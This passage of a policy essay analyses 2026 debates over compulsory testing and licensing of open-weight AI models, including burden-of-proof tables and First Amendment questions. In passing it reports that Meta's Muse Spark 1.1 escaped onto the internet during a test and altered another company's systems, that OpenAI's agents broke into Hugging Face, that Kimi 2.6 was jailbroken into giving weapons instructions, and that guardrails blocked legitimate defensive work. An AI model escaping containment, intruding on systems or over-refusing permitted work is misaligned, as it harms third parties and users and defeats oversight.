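The marginal-risk test is least helpful to an open model that leads the field. If gpt-oss had been stronger than every other model, comparing it with open models would only have shown how much it added. Comparing it with closed models would not have helped much either, because OpenAI was already treating its own ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A closed model is also a poor baseline for an open one, since its developer still controls access. OpenAI would have had to rely on the ceiling alone and show that K(C) was below T.

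That is becoming harder to show for the strongest models. Zhang quotes Anthropic's statement from February 2026 that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Anthropic was writing about Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that it can still restrict further. An open-weight developer with equally unclear results would have to make one final decision about release, and whether it could publish would depend on who bore the burden of proof.

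Wallace and colleagues expected open models to reach this point. If progress continued at a similar pace, they wrote, even small open models might reach High capability, and safe releases would then probably need new approaches. They suggested methods, such as Tampering Attack Resistance, that stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. In their view, then, worst-case testing could justify releasing gpt-oss without durable safeguards, but it would not be enough for much more capable models.

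## The summer 2026 dispute over compulsory testing of open models

Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, came close enough to the best closed models to alarm American officials less than a year after OpenAI released gpt-oss. It did so at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. For the next few weeks, companies, officials and commentators argued over whether the government should restrict such models, test them or leave them alone. None of the main participants proposed a durability requirement by name. Critics still accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a ban, because he had asked for compulsory tests.

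### Talk of restrictions and an open letter

The argument started before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. A week earlier, on 20 July 2026, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict Chinese open models. According to a summary in PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have denied Americans access to them without a licence. The White House had also considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all these efforts, but Kimi's rise had strengthened the position of those who wanted restrictions.

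The hosting order came closer to a de facto ban than anything else in the dispute. No company can honestly guarantee the security of a complex model that someone else trained, so a cautious host would have stopped offering Chinese models. But the condition applied to hosts, not developers, and was based more on where a model came from than on how dangerous it was.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, which is true only if Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 doesn't count as one. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. The online version of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*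 (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, but Anthropic did not sign.

Much of the letter was about economics. The signatories wrote that open weights keep customers from depending on one supplier and let companies use advanced models without training their own. They also admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that might drive innovation overseas.

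The signatories did not say whether they would accept a compulsory test before release. They favoured evaluation in general, and wanted "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is compatible with testing models in advance if a harmful ability demonstrated in a laboratory counts. If somebody must already have suffered harm, the protection would come too late, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

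### What Amodei asked for and what critics accused him of

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because people who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

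He also asked the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to act against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo compulsory tests before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks, along with alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

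In his post, Amodei wrote that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He did not ask for safeguards that survive tampering. He mentioned research by Anthropic and the software firm AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open weights safer, but he didn't make any such method a condition of release. He set no pass mark and did not say what should happen to a model that failed.

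He disagreed with the letter's signatories about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more, since a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Cybersecurity offers a good example for the signatories' view. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to investigate using advanced closed models, but the models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports. This is one case, and it doesn't tell us much about biology, where defenders need laboratories and factories as well as software.

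The accusations went well beyond the proposal. White House adviser David Sacks, who also attacked Amodei's June essay on regulation, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source had told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies proposed that the administration ban open-source models, but according to PPC Land, the source did not name the labs. Amodei spoke only for Anthropic, so his denial and the source's claim could both be true.

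Anthropic would gain commercially from rules that held back its open competitors, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies. The other side had interests too, since open models can increase sales of Nvidia's chips, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune. OpenAI's position was less clear. It signed the letter days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described it as warning policymakers about powerful open models alongside Anthropic.

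On 29 July the journalist Masnick (2026) answered Amodei on the technology site Techdirt in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a headline that continued "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Masnick expected open models to become basic infrastructure for new software, as Linux had for the internet. He argued that restrictions would be self-defeating because developers would build on foreign models instead. He also rejected the idea that distillation is theft and compared it to learning by reading.

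The headline overstates the proposal. People value open weights because they can modify them and run them privately, and Amodei did not propose to forbid either. The headline would be fair only if a model could not pass the tests while people remained free to do both.

### The White House leaves open models out

The government was already preparing its own review. In June President Trump signed an executive order asking major developers to voluntarily submit new models to the government 30 days before release, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The order gave officials 60 days to finish the details, and that deadline passed on 1 August with no public announcement.

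On 4 August officials told AI companies at a closed meeting that the review would not cover open-weight models. News reports differed on which models the officials meant. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasised Chinese models, while Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described an exemption for American ones. MacCarthy took the exemption to cover both, which fits The Standard's report that the review would apply only to closed models.

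The decision was a setback for Amodei, as The Straits Times noted, and a victory for the companies behind the letter. But the companies may not have been the only reason for it. The Standard suggested that the government wanted to help the United States compete with China. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross praised American open-source AI that week and said that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection applies to all models, so it doesn't explain why the review should cover only closed ones.

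MacCarthy used Meta to show how odd the exemption was. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. The rule would exempt the new model from the government's review because Meta was giving up control of it. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, although most companies that sell access to a closed model would lose far more than they gained.

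Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by 9 September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the secret review, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The review was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear, among other things, which models it covered. Outsiders therefore had no federal pass mark to examine, even for closed models.

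### Which pass mark would be a ban

It was still reasonable to see compulsory tests as a possible ban. MacCarthy, who supports such tests, acknowledges that they have little effect unless somebody can block the models that fail. If nobody says in advance what counts as passing, an examiner can set any standard. An examiner who considers how people will use an open model can't give it much credit for refusals that users can remove after downloading it. Depending on the standard, every capable open model might fail.

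The invented models Fir and Hazel, from the discussion of the European code, illustrate which standards would have that effect. Both score 20 with their refusals in place. An attacker who has the weights can raise Fir to 40, which is still below the threshold of 60, and Hazel to 85, which is above it. Hazel's developer can keep even determined users near 20 by hosting the model instead of releasing its weights.

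| Pass mark | Fir, open weights | Hazel, open weights | Hazel, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability is below 60 as released | passes | passes | passes |
| Safeguards survive a determined attacker | fails | fails | passes |
| Ability is below 60 after a realistic attack | passes | fails | passes |
| Ability is below 60 with no safeguards at all | passes | fails | fails |

Critics would be right about the second pass mark, which would stop both developers from publishing their weights even though a stripped copy of Fir is not dangerous. This assumes the law requires Fir to take the test. Amodei wanted to test "sufficiently capable" models. If that means models with a lot of dangerous ability, Fir would be exempt. But it could also mean models with high general ability or a high training cost. Some of those might contain very little knowledge of weapons, and a durability requirement would keep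 their weights private with no gain in safety.

Critics would be wrong to call the first pass mark a ban, because it would let through almost any open model that refused dangerous requests on the day of the test. It would also be nearly useless, because it would approve Hazel. The third, a capability ceiling, would block Hazel's weights but allow Fir, so it would ban dangerous open models and not open weights in general. The fourth would have the same effect on open models and would also block the hosted version of Hazel.

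In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft set out more exactly when the government could block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

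This standard would be very hard to describe as a ban on open weights. The government would have to persuade a judge that publishing Hazel created a risk of that size. Evidence that Hazel's refusals are easy to remove would help its case, but it would also need evidence of what the model could do without them. The draft was based on Anthropic's June framework, which would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion. Many open-model developers would fall outside it.

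Some safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Within three months, critics had accused Anthropic both of wanting to ban open models and of making dangerous models too hard to block. Although the bill was an early private draft, it is better evidence than the July post of how much power to block releases Anthropic would accept.

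Amodei's later proposals were broader. In August Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. On 30 November he published five principles for legislation, summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Government bodies or approved outsiders would test models from companies at or near the frontier. Authorities could halt a release that posed an unacceptable risk to society, or a model that had reached a given level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

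Those standards would be a durability requirement if they demanded safeguards that survive tampering, and a ceiling if they limited the harm that a released model could do. Congress may have to choose between the two. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that one group of business leaders wants the government to have authority to halt models with catastrophic risks.

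### One rule for open and closed models

Amodei and MacCarthy both want the same tests for open and closed models. Under the same test, a model can pass when its developer hosts it and fail when the developer publishes the weights, as in the third row of the table. Open-model advocates could object that a test that gives credit for monitoring favours the companies that can do it.

One response is that closed models are vulnerable too. Jailbreaks work on them, and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model by sending in training examples. MacCarthy argues that both this kind of fine-tuning and distillation can remove safety features, so weak safeguards on open models are no reason to treat those models differently. He gives no figures for how often such attacks succeed or what they cost.

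The usual reply is that a company can monitor how people use a closed model and cut off those who misuse it. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. If a customer's fine-tuning removes safeguards, the altered copy normally stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can inspect or delete it.

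Mindgard, an AI security testing company, spent a week getting Moonshot's open model Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. It jailbroke the model by interfering with its instructions, without retraining it. The same kind of attack might work on a closed model, but the developer could then change the filters for every user, whereas Moonshot could change them only on its own service.

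Monitoring also has limits. According to PPC Land, Anthropic admitted in a footnote to Amodei's post that it often can't identify accounts doing large-scale distillation until they have extracted a great deal. The people responsible use many fake accounts, and Anthropic has no control over the models they train. Masnick expects distilled models to be weaker than the original and to arrive later, but Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

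It therefore makes more sense to treat open and closed models equally by asking the same question about both than by running identical tests. An examiner could ask how much harm people could do with a model in the form its developer will release. Tests of a hosted model would include jailbreaks, misuse of any fine-tuning service and attempts to avoid detection, while tests of open weights would include tampering. A closed developer would have to show that its monitoring works, which addresses the letter's complaint about assuming that closed systems are safer by default. A dangerous open model would still be less likely to pass, because its developer has fewer ways to reduce the risk.

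### What a national rule can reach

An American rule can bind American developers, but Moonshot can publish a model from China without an American regulator's approval. If the rule stopped only American releases, people who wanted open models would have more reason to use foreign ones. Many already do. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to answer customers.

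How much a national rule would improve safety depends on how far behind foreign models are. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. Mozilla put the gap in general ability at just over four months in a September report, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Anthropic warned in April that its closed Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. By the institute's estimate, open models would reach a similar level between August and November.

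These figures compare open models with closed ones. To estimate how long blocking an American open model would help, one has to compare it with the best foreign open model instead. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that scores 75 on a measure of dangerous ability. If the best Chinese open model scores 60 and takes six months to reach 75, blocking the American release delays attackers by six months. If the Chinese model already scores 75, blocking the release achieves almost nothing and sends the American company's users to a competitor. Chinese companies dominate open weights, so the second case may be common, which supports the letter's warning about driving innovation overseas.

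However, a national rule can reach more than developers. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the models on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can bind all these companies. He argues that a ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and unattractive to ordinary businesses, just as gun laws reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison has a weakness, because a single copy of a model, unlike a stolen gun, can supply everyone who finds it.

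The government could also act before a model exists. Amodei argues that keeping advanced chips from China would make it harder to train dangerous models there, including models that American testing rules don't reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad.

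By late November the administration was still avoiding direct restrictions on open models. A White House official told Reuters that its policy was "strong support" for them, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. Officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models. These measures might reduce American dependence on China, but they would do little about criminals who download the weights, a point Amodei had made in July about a wider ban.

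Amodei accepted that his own proposal had a similar problem. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing such attacks. MacCarthy suggests making American safety tests a condition of selling to American customers, which would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to cooperate. That might influence a company like Moonshot, which sells hosted access as well as publishing weights. It would have less influence on a developer that gives its model away and isn't seeking American customers.

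## Who should have to prove safety: the 2026 licensing proposal

When a compulsory test gives no clear answer, the burden of proof determines whether the developer can publish the weights. This burden became a central issue in June 2026, when Amodei proposed a form of licensing for the most capable models. About seven weeks later, he denied wanting to ban open weights.

### Amodei's June proposal

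Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had so far backed transparency laws such as California's SB 53 because nobody had known what form the risks would take. Early rules, he argued, might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thought the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had changed that, and he now wanted binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

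Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results pointed to an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

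Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It offers lawmakers several options. In one of them, an agency could act against a developer only for these violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish the required reports and independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The risk assessment or the evaluation found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards.

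Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince whoever decides. This option gives the developer the burden of production, since failing to have its models evaluated is a violation. But the agency can't act on the level of risk unless someone has found that the risk is significant, so the developer wins if a competent evaluator with full access can't tell. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must convince the FAA that a design meets the rules before airlines can fly it, so this option is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

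The framework has no separate rule for open weights, and its remedies don't suit them well. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on access to models already deployed. Most of these take effect after release, when the agency could only punish an open-weight developer and block its next model.

### Burden and standard of proof

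The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. People arguing about who should prove safety often leave out the standard, though it can matter just as much.

Suppose a law sets a capability ceiling of 60. After testing a model, an examiner has some degree of confidence that it stays below the ceiling. The table shows the outcome for each combination of burden and standard of proof.

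| Confidence that the model is below 60 | Developer must show safety, more likely than not | Developer must show safety, 95% sure | Regulator must show danger, more likely than not | Regulator must show danger, 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | release | release | release | release |
| 70% | release | block | release | release |
| 30% | block | block | block | release |
| 3% | block | block | block | block |

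The burden of proof affects the outcome only in an exact tie if the standard is "more likely than not", but a 95% standard makes it decisive whenever the examiner's confidence that a model is under the threshold is between 5% and 95%. Much of the evidence about tampering probably leaves examiners in that range. If developers bear the burden and the standard is low, a model with a 30% chance of being over the threshold would still pass, which few supporters of strict rules would accept.

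Lawmakers can also change what has to be proved. A regulator would find it much easier to show that there is probably a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe than to show that a catastrophe is likely. A law that puts the burden on the government, but under which the government has to show only "a significant risk", can therefore be stricter than one that puts the burden on the developer.

### The "DMV for AI"

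David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar until March 2026, attacked this kind of licensing in August as "a DMV for AI". The DMV (Department of Motor Vehicles) is the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to Sacks, quotes him at length. He was discussing a plan for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He called the proposed body's independence "a total fig leaf" for a government agency that would approve models. He expected models to wait in line for their tests, and pointed out that the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, take years over new products. He argued that China would win as a result and that the system would end in regulatory capture, with the regulator serving the companies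 it is supposed to control.

Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Kahn also replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. He added that most people support licences for drivers and inspections for cars, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

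These examples show that licensing can coexist with competition when applicants know how to pass. In June, AI companies didn't know how to pass. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that officials had discovered a way to jailbreak Fable, which was only days old. Later that month, the government was approving access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", according to a Guardian report quoted in SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*.

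In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball argued that the administration had created a licensing system without knowing what it required. He predicted that the answer to every request for general release would be "no" until somebody wrote a standard. The restriction on Fable was temporary. But while OpenAI could serve selected customers as it waited, a developer that only publishes weights would have had nothing to offer. The June delays support Sacks's warning about queues, but they came from the lack of a standard, so they also support writing one.

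Sacks preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for harm that their defective products cause. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow down voluntarily if their models frightened them, instead of asking for a regulatory approval process. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes the usual objection that liability works only if the company can pay for the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe. With open weights, a victim would also have to show which model the attacker used and that it made a difference.

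Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* also quotes Sacks as saying of AI in general, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He has defended open models and was not talking about them here. But nobody controls a model once its weights are public, so this principle, taken literally, would be stricter than anything Amodei proposed.

### How far aircraft and medicines resemble model weights

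Aircraft, medicines and capable AI models are all useful products that can kill many people, and a buyer can't tell by looking whether one is safe. The maker knows the design and can test the product before anyone else. These similarities are a good reason to make AI developers produce evidence of safety, as aircraft and drug makers do. The comparison is weaker on what that evidence can show.

Engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail, such as metal fatigue or the loss of an engine, and have agreed on tests for them. A wing must hold one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. American rules require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate such a small probability from the failure rates of individual parts. No one has a similar method for open-weight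 models, where a small change to an attack can defeat a safeguard that passed every earlier test.

Medicines are closer to AI models in this respect. Nobody can work out all of a drug's side effects from its chemistry, so the FDA relies on trials. It weighs benefits against risks and doesn't require a drug to be harmless. Some side effects appear only after approval. In her newsletter, Farahany describes a proposal to copy the FDA's "adverse event reporting" for AI, so that policymakers would track real harms and rely less on guesses. Such reports can lead to a drug's withdrawal. They would come too late to withdraw an open-weight model, but they could inform the decision on the next one.

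Regulators can also ground a fleet of aircraft, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Hosted AI models are even easier to withdraw. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos for everyone in June, after what it called about 90 minutes' warning, because it couldn't check its users' citizenship. Amodei's proposed power to reverse a release would work on hosted models but not on weights that people have already downloaded, so the case for checking before release is stronger for open weights than for aircraft.

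The greatest difference from aircraft and drugs may be that harm from open weights often depends on what a third party intends. Most airworthiness tests ask whether an aircraft will fail in normal use, and drug trials involve patients who are trying to get better. But aviation also has rules about attackers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FAA required cockpit doors to resist small-arms fire and intruders, including blows of 300 joules. This durability requirement states how strong an attack the door must withstand, and manufacturers could meet it because they knew how to build such a door. AI developers don't yet know how to build an equivalent for open weights, except perhaps in the narrow case of filtered biological knowledge.

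Amodei's essay also contains a good argument against too heavy a burden of proof. He complained that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, in part because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and may be unsafe. If AI makes drugs more reliable, he wants regulators to be less sceptical. Advocates of open models could argue similarly that many open releases have not led to a catastrophe. However, those models were weaker, so their record is weak evidence about the models that licensing would cover.

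### The argument for making developers prove safety

The supporters' argument can be set out in steps:

1. Nobody can take back published weights.
2. The developer knows most about the model and gains most from its release.
3. If the release goes wrong, outsiders bear most of the harm.
4. When someone wants to take an irreversible step for their own gain and at other people's risk, doubt should count against it.
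5. So a developer that can't show that its model is safe should not publish the weights.

The first step is sound. The second is half right. The developer does know the training data and can test the model before anyone else, but it doesn't always gain the most. A company that gives away its weights collects only part of their value, and the rest goes to the people who use and adapt them. The company may test too little because outsiders bear the harm, but it may also abandon a worthwhile release if proving safety is expensive, because outsiders would have received much of the benefit.

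Irreversibility alone does not justify the fourth step, because refusing to publish can also cause lasting harm, for instance if a hospital suffers an attack that a better defensive tool would have stopped. Irreversibility does show that a developer should collect evidence before publishing, while the evidence can still change the decision. Whether remaining doubt should block the release also depends on how bad the harm could be.

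### The argument that no developer could prove it

Opponents reason as follows:

1. The safety of an open model depends on every future attack, and no set of tests can cover them all.
2. A refusal costs real benefits, but nobody sees them.
3. Large established companies can best afford whatever proof the law demands.
4. A burden that nobody can discharge is a prohibition.

It is hard to prove by testing that an attack won't work. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an attack fails in all of n independent attempts, one can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 2% therefore takes about 150 failures in a row, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even then, the result applies only to the attack that the testers tried.

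This rules out certainty, but a law can require less. A developer can avoid much of the problem by showing that its model has little dangerous ability even after a strong attack, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that safeguards must hold against everyone, but much weaker against a capability ceiling that only has to hold against attackers with a stated budget.

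Regulators have a reason to refuse licenses too often. An official who approves a model that criminals then use can expect to face hearings, while hardly anyone will blame an official for useful tools that were never built. For example, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and proprietary models helps defensive AI tools spread. If so, a refusal could reduce that protection without anyone noticing. But the attacks that a refusal prevents also go unnoticed, so this doesn't show that officials should never refuse.

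Anthropic's framework exempts developers below its thresholds for revenue and research spending. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, a million-dollar attack on its own model, like the one OpenAI imagined, would cost 0.1% of that budget. The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against a law without such exemptions. But an exemption based on company size would also cover a small developer with a dangerous model.

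### A worked example with uncertain risk

An invented model called Rowan shows how doubt affects the decision. Let b be the benefit of publishing Rowan's weights, h the harm if this leads to a catastrophe, and p the probability that it does. As in Learned Hand's formula, release is favoured if

b > p × h

Suppose b is $200 million and h is $10 billion. The two sides are equal when p is 2%, so the developer should publish the weights if p is lower and keep them private if it is higher.

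Suppose the tests show only that p is between 0.5% and 5%. A developer who must show that p is below 2% will fail, and so will a regulator who must show that it is above 2%, so the burden of proof decides the outcome. Someone who wants the best result on average has to judge which values are more likely. If 0.5% and 5% are the only possibilities and equally likely, the average is 2.75%, the expected harm is $275 million, and Rowan stays private. If 0.5% is three times as likely as 5%, the average falls to about 1.6%, the expected harm is $162.5 million, and release is better by $37.5 million. Two reasonable people could easily differ that much about the odds after reading the same test results.

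They might also wait for better evidence. Suppose a further study would reveal whether p is 0.5% or 5%, and the delay would reduce the benefit by d million dollars. With the three-to-one odds, the two choices are worth, in millions of dollars:

- Publish now: 200 − 162.5 = 37.5
- Wait for the study: ¾ × (200 − d − 50) = 112.5 − 0.75d

The factor of ¾ is the chance that the study finds the lower risk. The developer then publishes, and the expected harm is $50 million. If the study finds the higher risk, the developer keeps the weights private and neither gains nor loses anything. Waiting is better if d is less than 100. If the delay costs $40 million, waiting is worth $82.5 million, more than twice as much as publishing now. If it costs $120 million, waiting is worth only $22.5 million. Delay can be expensive for open models because newer ones soon overtake them. If the study is inconclusive,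 the developer loses d and gains nothing from waiting.

The formula is less useful for the worst harms. If h is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the formula favours release only if p is below 0.002%, and no experiment could establish a figure that small. A regulator who applied the formula strictly could block almost any model by imagining a large enough disaster. A capability threshold limits this problem, because the regulator has to show that the model has a dangerous ability before such remote possibilities count against the developer.

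### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

The First Amendment's protection of speech may limit how much proof the US government can demand. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking without permission. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

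The closest precedent is a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. The government classified strong encryption as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish a program he had written. As SAN recounts, a federal judge ruled that code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the restrictions unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but it never issued a final ruling because the government loosened the rules first.

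Even a clear ruling on Bernstein's program might not have covered AI models. People can read source code, as Lawfare, a legal publication, pointed out in its account of the case, whereas weights are mostly instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have "a clear claim" to count as pure speech because they model human expression. Laws restricting them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's output isn't really communication between people, but accepts that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal regulation after a series of Supreme Court rulings.

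The classic list of protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court, and the court must decide promptly. Later rulings relaxed these conditions for permit systems that don't judge the content of speech, though such systems still need clear standards and access to a court. It is hard to say whether a test of AI models would judge the content of speech. Examiners would measure what a model can do, but that includes producing text, such as instructions for making a weapon.

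If the full *Freedman* conditions applied, a law probably couldn't make the developer prove that its model is safe. One option in Anthropic's framework comes close to meeting those conditions. Under it, the agency would have to sue, and any emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The bipartisan bill under negotiation in the Senate before the November election would give companies less protection. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that the government could block a model it considered unsafe, leaving the company to challenge the decision in federal court. The model would presumably stay blocked in the meantime.

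Current practice offers even less. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the June order a prior restraint or licensing system and said the government had named neither the threat nor its legal authority. In October, the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objected that no published threshold or statute limits such orders, so an administration could use them against a company it considers "too woke". A deadline would matter a great deal to open-weight developers, because an agency without one could delay a release indefinitely without having to prove anything.

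### What remains of each argument

The supporters are right that developers should have to produce evidence before they publish the weights of a very capable model. Developers can do this more cheaply than anyone else, and a release can't be undone if the evidence comes later. Doubt can also reasonably count against a model once tests have found an ability that could contribute to mass deaths. Neither point justifies a presumption against open models in general. A developer whose model is far below the threshold should be able to pass with a fairly simple test.

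The opponents are right that a burden of proof amounts to a ban if the law demands certainty or never says how much evidence is enough. But they have not shown that every burden of proof has this effect, since OpenAI produced relevant evidence about gpt-oss. To avoid a ban by default, a law would have to state the threshold, the attacker budget and the standard of proof, and give the examiner a deadline.

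The two sides still disagree about models like the hypothetical Cedar, when tests leave it unclear whether the model is over the threshold. If the danger is a cyberattack with limited damage, there is a good case for making the regulator prove the model is over the threshold, since delay also harms defenders. If the danger is a pandemic, the possible loss is so large that the developer should have to prove the model is under the threshold or keep the weights private. The First Amendment may not allow that second rule if courts decide that weights are speech.

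## GLM-5.3 and the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework: staged release

When tests leave it unclear whether a model is too dangerous to publish, the developer can release it in stages. The developer might first let a few trusted testers use the model, then sell access as a hosted service, and publish the weights last, stopping at any point if the results are alarming. A related option is gated access, where only people the developer approves can use or download the model.

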